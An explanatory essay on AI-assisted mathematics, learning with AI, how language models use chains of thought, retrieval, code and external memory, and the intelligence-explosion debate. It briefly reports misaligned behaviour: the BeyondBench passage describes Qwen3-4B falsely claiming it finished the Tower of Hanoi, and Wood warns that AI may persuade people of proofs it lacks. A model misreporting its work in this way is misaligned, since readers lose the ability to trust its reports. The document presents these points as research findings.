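In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A point in the middle of a large square grid has four others at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid until the distance 5 becomes 1 therefore gives about three times as many unit pairs. By choosing better distances as the grid grew, Erdős made the number of pairs per point rise without limit, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs stays below *n*<sup>1.01</sup>, *n*<sup>1.001</sup>, or *n* to any other fixed power above 1 once *n* is large enough.

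In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians then published their own version of the proof with comments. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) shows what comprehending a machine's result can involve.

Will Sawin explained why people had missed it. The points of a grid can stand for numbers, with (3, 4) for the complex number 3 + 4i, so it is natural to try the same construction with another number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. Sawin's calculation shows that this gives Erdős's result again for any number system, so nobody had a reason to think the choice mattered. The AI system instead kept the size of the piece fixed and used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems.

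Sawin also simplified the argument. The AI proof relied on many primes behaving in a special way at the same time, and he saw that one is enough. His proof takes a few pages. The exponent it guarantees is only about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup> above 1, which is still enough to disprove the conjecture. He then asked whether the method would work for two related problems, one in three dimensions, and explained the obstacles. The group also traced the ideas to earlier papers that the AI proof had not properly credited.

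Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, asked whether the disproof had taught mathematicians something new about the subject, and answered with a moderate yes. It showed that number theory has much more to offer on such questions than people had suspected, but it brings no powerful new tool for geometry.

This proof was unusually easy to digest, because it was short and specialists already knew its ingredients. Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He guesses that an expert could reconstruct this one from hints to look for a counterexample, generalise the grid and use number systems of increasing complexity, with perhaps a few others. Victor Wang remarks that people might have been less willing to check the details if the argument had been somewhat longer. OpenAI's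 Navier–Stokes proof is much longer, at 166 pages.

Melanie Matchett Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. A reader who can only follow a fluent explanation will not notice that the proof is wrong, but one who can simplify the argument or extend it to a new case has a good chance of doing so.

Physicists sometimes rebuild a proof by computer to see how it works. In *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026) numerically carried out the construction in a difficult proof that some disordered chains of quantum particles do not conduct heat normally. The proof guarantees a minimum frequency for certain rare stretches of the chain that block heat. Where they could compare the two, they found that these stretches were one to ten million times more common than the guaranteed minimum.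 The calculation supports the proof's explanation and shows how cautious its bounds are, which a checker that only reported "correct" could not have shown.

### Learning with AI and learning less

The nine mathematicians and the grandmasters were experts who wanted to understand. Students and programmers often just want to finish, and experiments on them give mixed results. In each experiment in the table, some participants used AI while they studied or worked, and then everyone took a test without it.

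| Study and test | With AI earlier | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor and Reyes: test straight after studying | about 64% | 56% |
| Contractor and Reyes: test a week later | about 54% | 50% |
| Shen and Tamkin: quiz on a new programming library | 50% | 67% |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*: accurately recalled a line of their own code | 48% | 85% |
| *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*: quiz on a piece of code, out of 4 | 3.22 | 3.23 |

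The most favourable result comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The half who could use AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. A week later, they wrote better essays without AI.

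Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found the opposite with 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar code library. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, among 55 students, those with ChatGPT finished one task in about half the time but remembered less of what they had submitted. In a later test, 41% of them could not recall a single line, compared with 4% of the others. They may have remembered less partly because they spent less time on the code. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment everyone had the same amount of time, which may be one reason the results with AI were better there.

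In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI made no difference to how well people understood code. But those who used it reacted 11.2% more slowly to a signal used to measure mental effort, and they were still slower during the quiz, when they no longer had the AI. Checking and following the AI's output seems to have taken at least as much effort as the AI saved.

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they have it. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to classify 61% of the students who used AI as working with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% as having it do the work. The students who had AI write for them handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. However, the students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with.

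Experiments that assign the kind of AI at random avoid this problem. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey either an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI for their mathematics practice. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but those students then did 17% worse in an exam than students who had practised without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and exam results were about the same as without AI. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a smaller trial with 54 people learning to solve programming problems. The people who learned most had an assistant that would not give complete solutions and a workbench where they could run and repair their own code. They learned more than people whose assistant had the same restriction but who had no workbench. So it helps when learners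 have to do the reasoning themselves and can see at once whether it worked.

Students in Bastani's study who had done worse because of the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues found a similar misjudgement when 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic questions from the American law school entrance test. They got about three more questions right than people normally do, but overestimated their scores by about four. Those who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. Such misjudgement is not inevitable, since the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly well. Still, anyone who feels they have understood a chatbot's explanation would do well to try the three questions before relying on that feeling.

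### From a checked proof to a textbook

Mathematicians face the same problem as a profession. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, asks what they want when they say they want to solve a problem. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon do a good share of research-level mathematics. He begins with the simplest goal, to solve as many problems as possible, and adds a stage each time the goal turns out to be too weak:

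1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone checks it, because many claimed proofs are wrong.
3. Someone writes it up so that others can follow it, because a checked proof may be one that nobody understands.
4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it, and begin to use it in their own work.
5. It becomes part of the standard theory. Mathematicians find its natural general form and the right proof, which is often not the first one, and teach it to students.

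AI has sped up the first two stages most. In an independent trial called First Proof, experts set ten research problems whose solutions had never been online. For seven of them, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Proof assistants can do much of the checking. Tao expects AI to get better at writing up proofs too, but he warns that the writing can be too smooth. When people write a proof, a careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the difficulty was and where to slow down. Text that makes every step look equally easy lacks these signals, so it is hard to learn from even though it is pleasant to read.

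The last two stages depend on other people's attention. Referees are volunteers, and a new textbook treatment needs broad agreement among specialists. An author with a faster AI system can't speed up either stage much. Tao therefore expects proofs to pile up before each of the later stages, a problem he calls "proof indigestion".

Suppose that AI produces 100 checked proofs a month in some field, and that people can turn 30 a month into readable papers, digest 10 of those papers and work one of the digested results into the standard theory. After a year, 840 proofs have no readable paper, 240 papers are undigested, and 108 digested results are not yet in the standard theory. If AI then produces 200 proofs a month, the backlog of proofs without papers grows more than twice as fast, and the standard theory still gains only twelve results a year.

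The later stages matter because, as Tao points out, many applications become possible only after mathematicians have fully digested a theory. AI systems also learned their mathematics from the textbooks and papers that this slow work produced. Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no person can explain is incomplete even if a proof assistant has checked it. By that standard, the Riemann hypothesis proof was incomplete when Alpöge announced it, since he did not yet fully understand it.

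One objection to Tao's rule is that a checked theorem is useful before anyone understands it. Engineers and other mathematicians can rely on the statement, and withholding it would waste the machine's result. The rule concerns what mathematicians should publish as finished work, so it is compatible with this objection if people can share checked results without calling them finished.

Cainelli and colleagues describe the solutions that OpenAI sent them as poorly written and in need of substantial work. They plan to give the documents to researchers who want to digest them, rather than post them all as papers. Groups would announce which result they are working on, find out which of its ideas are new, write a readable account and present it at conferences. They ask others to wait for that account before building on a result, because otherwise poorly understood papers would build on one another.

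## How AI systems use notes, code and external memory

The AI agents that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof wrote about 130 billion tokens, about 130,000 times what a language model with a million-token context window can take into account at once. Like people, AI systems get around such limits by writing things down, looking things up and running programs.

### A context window is more like a page than a memory

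GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a context window of 272,000 tokens, or about 200,000 words. A person would take 14 hours to read that much. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, has a window of a million tokens.

A context window resembles working memory in some ways. It holds a limited amount of material for the current task, and its contents do not change the model itself. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, describes a model without tools as essentially stateless, because nothing carries over from one use of the network to the next except the text it receives. Trott also summarises a framework that compares the parts of an AI system to kinds of human memory. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are like memory for skills, such as riding a bicycle. A searchable database is like memory for facts, such as Paris being the capital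 of France, and the text a model writes while working towards an answer is like working memory.

Human working memory and a language model's context have different limits. A person can hold only about four chunks but can replace one with another. A model's context can hold the exact words of several books, but the model can only add text at the end, not erase any. Its tighter limit is on how much computation it can do for each token. Most language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, each of which combines information from different parts of the text. The model produces one token each time the text goes through all the layers, so it uses the same number of layers per token for a hard question as for an easy one.

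A model that has to answer 47 × 68 straight away has a problem, because it must start with the leading digits of 3196, which the school method finds last, after all the carrying. If the model first writes the partial products, 376 and 2820, it can spread the work over many tokens and read the earlier results back from its context window. The text a model writes between the question and the answer is called a chain of thought, and companies now train "reasoning models" to write long ones.

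### What written steps make possible

Barrington's five cards show why some problems need written steps. Suppose "turn" moves every card one place to the right and the last card to the front, and "swap" exchanges the first two cards. If the instructions are turn, swap, turn, turn, swap, the card that starts in place 1 is in places 2, 1, 2, 3 and 3 after each instruction. A model that writes down the card's place each time needs only the last place and the next instruction to find the next one.

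A model that answers immediately has to process the whole list of instructions in one pass. It could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 instructions takes ten rounds and a million takes twenty, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the network has layers. A layer can do more than one round's work, but theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

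Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a model gains from different numbers of written steps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. In the table, *n* is the input length in tokens.

| Written steps | Steps for *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Only problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, even if each part can take a vote over any number of inputs |
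| About log *n* | 10 | At most what a computer can do with a memory that grows as log *n* |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Anything that needs only a fixed number of states, such as following one of the five cards |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* |

Merrill and Sabharwal did not identify a specific problem that a logarithmic number of steps helps with. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes the field as showing that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

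The proof has the model write one token for each step of a Turing machine. Because the model cannot erase its earlier text as a person with a pencil can, it keeps a log instead of a tape. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To work out which symbol the machine reads next, the model adds up all the moves to get the current square, then finds what the machine last wrote there. If the machine wrote a 1, moved right, wrote a 0 and moved left, the moves cancel out, so it is back at the 1.

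Merrill and Sabharwal's model is an idealised one:

- Its numbers get more precise as the text gets longer, at a rate proportional to the logarithm of the length. This is just enough to tell positions apart.
- When it looks back at earlier text, it gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the others.
- Each position can look only at the tokens before it and not at itself.
- One of the standard operations, which rescales the numbers inside the network, works in a slightly more general way than usual.

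The results about what transformers can do depend on all four conditions, while those about what they cannot do depend only on the first. The claim that written steps extend what transformers can do also depends on the unproved belief that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the five-card problem.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The model's context window must also hold everything it has written. For an input of 1,000 tokens, *n*² steps would fill a million-token window, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical. In principle, written steps therefore do for a transformer what paper did for Turing's human calculator, but with no guarantee about how long the computation will take.

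According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a model with a fixed number of layers can use a chain of thought to solve problems whose steps must be done in order. Without a chain of thought, it would need a number of layers proportional to the number of steps.

### Looking things up and running code

A model can also search for text outside its context window. The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation, which Smart and colleagues used to build Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Andy Clark's philosophy.

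1. They split 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words in all, into 7,931 paragraphs.
2. A second model turned each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a user asks a question, a program turns it into a list of the same kind and finds the 20 paragraphs with the closest lists.
4. The program pastes these paragraphs above the question, and the language model, in this case GPT-3.5, writes an answer.

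The model's weights stay the same. When asked "Who is Otto?" without the paragraphs, GPT-3.5 described the German origins of the name, but with the paragraphs it described the man with the notebook.

Retrieval can fail even when the answer is in the store. Smart's team also tried splitting the books into 1,086 longer sections, and this version of Digital Andy failed to retrieve the fact that Clark had a cat called Lolo. The cat appears in one paragraph, and the numbers for a whole section mostly reflect its main topic. The method also finds only text that resembles the question, so a question about cold fingers might not bring up a paper on fish oil.

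A model handles exact calculation better by writing a program. An ordinary computer runs it, and the output goes into the model's context window. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti reported in 2020 that GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10 correctly but gave 50000 as the solution of x + 40000 = 100000. Smart and colleagues could not reproduce this mistake with a later ChatGPT. They point out that people without tools are not good at hard sums either, and ask why a model should not use a calculator as people do.

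### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi, a nineteenth-century puzzle, became the main test case for what models can do without such help. Discs of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

To move ten discs, the player has to move the top nine out of the way, then the largest disc, and then the nine back on top of it. Nine discs take 511 moves, so ten take 511 + 1 + 511 = 1,023. In general, *n* discs take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves.

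The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a simple solution. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disc goes to the next peg, always in the same direction around the pegs. Its first move is to the spare peg if the number of discs is even, and to the target peg if it is odd. Every even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disc where it is. Someone with real discs has to remember only the direction and whether the smallest disc moves next, because they can see everything else on the pegs. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 17 minutes at one move a second. Without discs or paper, the same person would have to keep track of where all ten discs are, and few people could do this for that many moves.

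*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to write out every move without tools, with 25 trials at each puzzle size. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five discs. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and their accuracy fell to about zero with more. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

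Two other findings made the paper famous. When the puzzles got too hard, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room to write much more. They also failed at about the same level of difficulty when the prompt contained the method and they only had to carry it out.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi without a long chain of thought. Its first 22 moves were correct, but at move 23, when it should have moved the smallest disc, it put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It made 40 more moves and then stated that all the discs were on the target peg. It had stopped after 63 moves, the minimum for six discs, while seven discs need 127.

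### Did the models fail to reason or fail to type?

Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the paper with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. He argued that Apple had tested how much the models could write. At about ten tokens a move, a 13-disc solution takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude could produce. The models sometimes stopped early, writing that they did so to keep the answer from getting too long.

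A long list of moves is also correct only if every move is right. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 99.99%, it has about a 36% chance of writing out all 1,023 moves for ten discs correctly. At 99.9%, the chance is about 1 in 28,000. Lawsen rejects this argument as evidence of a fundamental limit because it assumes that a model cannot notice and correct its mistakes.

Lawsen's most damaging point was that Apple had counted the models' failures on impossible versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, as errors. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, this is impossible for six or more pairs.

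Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs. Writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens, but the programs took under 5,000 and were nearly always right. The program needs only the rule that moving *n* discs means moving *n* − 1, then one, then *n* − 1 again. Lawsen said he ran too few trials for good statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version of their paper, which removed the impossible puzzles and the towers with more than 12 discs. But the models had failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and they made most of their mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi long before reaching their output limit. The researchers had not allowed tools because they wanted to test reasoning, as a teacher might ask a student to integrate by hand. They added that one can use a tool without understanding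 the problem, as Searle's Chinese room illustrates.

I think each side is right about something different. Apple's results are good evidence that these models could not reliably carry out a long exact procedure in text. They are much weaker evidence that the models didn't understand the puzzle, since a person who slips at move 40 while working without discs may still understand it. The program is also weak evidence of understanding, because it is in many textbooks and the models had probably seen it often.

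Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations by changing the help that a model gets. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position each time. Even with these short answers, the model began to fail at about eight discs, so output length was not the whole problem. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory did worse, struggling with as few as four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress. On versions of River Crossing that have a solution, Gemini did well even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few ways to succeed.

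Zhao Song and colleagues (2025) gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for Apple's puzzles, and reported that the reasoning models' accuracy no longer collapsed as the puzzles grew. Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, they gave the method and the current position to several fresh calls of a small model, which voted on what to do.

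A simplified calculation shows why voting helps. Suppose a single call is wrong 1% of the time and mistakes are independent. With one call per move, a million moves would contain about 10,000 mistakes. If seven calls vote on each move, at least four must be wrong to produce a mistake, which happens about once in three million moves. Voting works here only because the method was known in advance and each move could be worked out separately. The programmers in Ought's relay had neither advantage.

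All the models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers of discs at which they failed are out of date. The lasting finding is that the same model can fail at eight discs or succeed at 15 or 20, depending on what it can write down and what work it can hand over to code.

### What happens when the window fills up

A model cannot always use all the text in its context window. Models get less accurate as the window fills, which researchers call "context rot". *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5 on three kinds of task, with texts from about 8,000 to a million tokens long, and found that accuracy fell faster on some tasks than on others.

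In the easiest test, the model has to find one phrase in a large amount of unrelated text. GPT-5 did this well at any length that fitted in its context window. In the second, OOLONG, it has to classify nearly every line of a text and combine the results, for example by counting how many questions in a list are about a place. Accuracy fell at much shorter lengths. In the third, OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on nearly every *pair* of lines. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on texts of 32,000 tokens, although its window could hold eight times as much. People had similar trouble with Halford's graphs, even though all the information was in view.

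Psychologists' tests give a less clear picture. In the *n*-back task, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each matches the one *n* places earlier. Dongyu Gong and colleagues gave this task to ChatGPT in 2023. It got worse as *n* increased, and they concluded that its capacity limit was strikingly like a human's. But the earlier letters were still in the model's context window. Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis argued in 2024 that models that do badly on this task do so partly because they do not understand or keep to the instructions. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, and neither shows that a language model has a small memory store like a person's.

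### Notes that outlast the window

An agent that works for days produces more text than its context window can hold. The usual remedy is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary of what is in it and continues from the summary.

Each summary leaves something out, and the next one can contain only what survived. If each detail has a 95% chance of surviving each round of compaction, only about 36% of the details will be left after 20 rounds. A mistake in a summary is also hard to correct, because the text needed to detect it is gone.

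Zhang and colleagues object that compaction assumes some early details are safe to forget. In their tests, it worked well for questions whose answers were in a few documents, but hardly worked when the answer depended on every line. The table shows GPT-5's scores out of 100 on four tasks. The last column is for their own method, which uses one level of calls to a smaller model.

| Task and length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | Recursive Language Model |
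| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about program code, 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG, 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they did not fit in its context window. The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction, because the team saved money by using a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, to write the summaries.

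### Searching a text by program

A Recursive Language Model keeps a long text outside the main model's context window, as a variable in a programming environment. The main model receives only a description of the text, such as its length and first few lines. It then writes code that looks at parts of the text, cuts it into pieces, calls a language model on each piece and stores the answers in other variables. Only the beginning of whatever the code prints enters the main model's window, so the window fills slowly.

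Suppose a language model is given a list of 2,000 questions and has to find every pair in which one question is about a person and the other about a place. There are 1,999,000 pairs, far too many to check in a chain of thought. The model can write a program that splits the list into 40 batches of 50 and asks a smaller model to label the questions in each batch. An ordinary loop then goes through the labels and writes out the matching pairs. The smaller model does only the part that requires understanding the questions, so it makes 2,000 judgments instead of nearly two million.

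The program assembles the final list, so the method also gets round the limit on how much a model can write. In tests on 1,000 documents, the method cost an average of 99 cents a question. The team estimated that having the cheaper GPT-5-mini read all the documents would cost $1.50 to $2.75.

Much of the gain on very long texts comes from keeping the text outside the context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on the documents when the text was in a file it could search, slightly higher than the Recursive Language Model. But it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, where being able to call a model from inside a program matters most.

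The method's success depends on how well the model divides up the problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, the method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6. Chess scores rose from 36.6 to 93.0, but mathematics scores fell from 26.0 to 5.6. When the prompt included hints on how to split up the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 and the overall score to 65.6.

When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5's helpers call helpers of their own, its score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58.0 to 76.0 with three levels. Qwen3-Coder, an open model that makes more errors in its code, often did worse with more levels, because a failed program at one level left the level above with nothing to use. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Deeper recursion led to redundant calls and answers in the wrong format, and it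 sharply increased running time and token use.

Training may reduce these problems. Zhang's team trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the method on unrelated tasks. Its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

### Whether a model with a database has an extended mind

A model that relies on an external store looks rather like Otto with his notebook. Smart and colleagues, including Clark, ask whether Digital Andy is an extended system in the same sense, with the database as part of it. They leave open whether a language model has beliefs. Someone who thinks it does not can still ask whether the database is part of the system's computation, rather than its thought.

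They found two difficulties. The first, the *redundancy problem*, came up when they switched off the database and told GPT-3.5 to answer as Andy Clark. It answered some questions almost as well as Digital Andy and correctly described both Otto and "wideware", one of Clark's terms. It must have learned about Clark's work in training, whereas Otto presumably needs his notebook because the address is not in his head.

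Smart and colleagues do not think this redundancy matters much, as long as the model uses the retrieved text. Inga, likewise, could use a notebook without needing one. The evidence suggests that the model does use the text. Its answers occasionally mentioned the retrieved information, despite instructions not to. And when they asked about the "dark room problem", a puzzle for Clark's theory that the brain constantly predicts its input, only the version with the database connected the puzzle to that theory. The redundancy problem would not arise with a store of unpublished papers.

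The *agency problem* is harder. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, the app, rather than the language model, receives the question, searches the database, pastes in the paragraphs, calls the model and shows the user the answer.

Smart and colleagues put the problem to Digital Andy by asking about a case in which someone else looks things up for Otto. It replied that Otto's mind could still be extended. They agree only if the helper, whom they call George, is responding to Otto's requests or anticipating what he needs. In their system, everything begins and ends with the app, so the model could equally be called part of the app's extended system. They conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify. In a footnote, they attribute this view to the lead author and say that the three of them disagree about how much the agency problem matters.

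They expect a different verdict for systems in which the model starts the search. In "active" retrieval, the system searches only when the model's draft answer contains words to which the model gave a low probability. An agent can also search the web without being told to. This deals with both problems, because the search happens when the model's own knowledge falls short and is triggered by the model's output.

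Even with an agent, an outer program still runs the search and pastes in the result. But it does so in response to what the model wrote, much as Otto's hand opens the notebook because of what he wants. A Recursive Language Model is even more like Otto because it must itself select which part of the text to look at.

Otto's notebook was a good case partly because he decides when to look something up. He had also accepted its contents in the past, and he trusts them automatically. An agent's own notes nearly meet these last two conditions, because the agent wrote them and will usually act on them. A web page it has just found does not, for the same reason that Otto does not already believe everything in the telephone directory. An agent that trusts its notes automatically will also act on any mistakes in them.

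Otto has one brain and one notebook, but a company can run thousands of agents with the same weights at once, each with its own notes. If the notes are part of the mind, these are thousands of different minds that share most of their parts, and two of them could hold conflicting beliefs about where the museum is.

Trott suggests asking instead which parts of a system produce a given result. For the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, the language model wrote a short program, and an ordinary computer running it would make the 32,767 moves. Someone who wants an arithmetic tutor needs to know whether the model or its calculator gets the sums right, because a version without the calculator may get them wrong.

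## Whether the same tools help AI systems more than people

A person who can program could also solve the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi by writing a few lines of code. People and AI systems can use the same computers, libraries and proof assistants, so it isn't obvious that AI systems gain more from them. The argument that AI systems do rests mainly on speed and copying.

### What AI systems can do with tools that people can't

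Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys what a mind running on a computer could do that a human mind can't, such as move to faster hardware, copy itself and hand its skills to the copies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages of this kind, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Both works discuss hypothetical systems and were written years before anyone had built a language model that uses tools. Some of what they predicted has happened, usually in a weaker form.

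Bostrom began by comparing speeds. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Language models handle text much faster than people, but by a far smaller factor. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, about 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, or 1,800 words a minute. That is about 35 times as fast as the average volunteer types and nearly eight times as fast as people read. About 76,000 people would have had to read without a break to keep up with the whole group. These figures are rough, because OpenAI gave round numbers and agents spend some of their time waiting for tools.

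Language models read faster than they write because they can process many tokens of a prompt at once but have to produce their own tokens one at a time. A person would need 14 hours to read a prompt that fills GPT-5's context window, while a commercial model usually starts to answer a prompt of that length within a minute or two. The model therefore reads several hundred times faster than a person, but its accuracy falls when the answer depends on many parts of a long text.

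Companies can also enlarge a context window, whereas training barely enlarges a person's working memory. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is almost 500 times as long. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so 500 times as much text takes about 250,000 times as many comparisons, though developers have found shortcuts. Bostrom expected larger working memories to let machines intuitively grasp relationships that people can handle only by "plodding calculation". Longer windows haven't done this. GPT-5 still needed a program to do the plodding calculation of comparing the pairs of lines in a long text.

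AI models gain more than people do from practice with tools. A company can have a model attempt thousands of programming tasks with real tools, score the results automatically, and adjust the weights to make successful sequences of actions more likely. Every copy the company runs afterwards starts with the skill. Steve Faloon needed more than 230 hours to learn to remember 79 digits, and the next student had to start from the beginning. Sotala imagined minds that could exchange skills as self-contained modules. Companies usually have to copy the whole set of weights instead, but the effect for tool use is much the same.

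AI systems have been copied on roughly the scale predicted. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself if it took over as many computers as the best malware of the time had infected. OpenAI ran nearly that many agents without taking over anyone's computers.

Bostrom imagined a billion copies of an AI that synchronise their databases, so that each knows everything that any of them learned in the past hour. Agents can share a store of notes, but each has to read a note before using it. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 1.5 billion tokens an hour, enough to fill 1,500 of the largest context windows. No agent could read all of that, so they had to summarise and select, as large organisations of people do.

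Sotala and Bostrom both thought that copies of an AI system with a common goal could cooperate without conflict, but such copies can still plan badly. For example, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro moved discs back and forth on the Tower of Hanoi.

Finally, many tools take and return text, so a language model can write a search query, a program or a line of Lean in the same way as it writes its chain of thought, and read the result as more text. A person has to type the request and read the result at ten or twenty bits a second. The model has no such advantage with physical tools such as a microscope or a wrench. Even with a calculator, it has to stop, write a request and wait for the answer, so this connection carries much less information than the connections inside its own network.

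Sotala warned that nearly all the advantages that don't come from hardware depend on minds being easy to modify. Companies can retrain a language model, but nobody understands its weights well enough to edit them the way a programmer edits code.

### Chollet's argument that intelligence is in the tools

People also use AI systems as tools, so a mathematician who runs 10,000 agents is not competing with them. Whatever the agents gain from a proof assistant can also benefit the mathematician, though the benefit is limited by how much the mathematician still has to read.

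François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, made a more general argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He was answering people who expect an AI system slightly better than its designers to build a better one, and so on, until AI far surpasses humans. Chollet objects that most intelligence is in books, mathematics, computers and institutions, and that a brain is only one module in that larger system.

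Chollet's evidence is that exceptional brains alone achieve little. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and few problems to practise on. Today, people with extremely high IQs do not solve problems that everyone else finds impossible or gain unusual control over their circumstances. An AI system with a superhuman brain would therefore probably do no better than a clever person of its time. Civilisation as a whole improves its tools, and whenever one part speeds up, some other part becomes the bottleneck. He points out that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, although science had grown.

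If Chollet is right, a model with a million-token context window and a person who can hold four chunks in working memory will get about equally far with the same tools. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with things such as technological artefacts.

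Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main objection is that Chollet's argument would also prove that humans can't do much better than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees are parts of a larger system too. The cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but that was no evidence of what a different kind of brain could do. Human geniuses are a poor guide to this for the same reason, since Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster.

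Yudkowsky also gives the board game Go as a counterexample. Over many centuries, people built up shared knowledge of the game in games, books and schools. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed all of that knowledge after three days of playing against itself. A single system can therefore surpass what a civilisation has stored, at least on one problem, and Yudkowsky asks why designing AI systems should be different.

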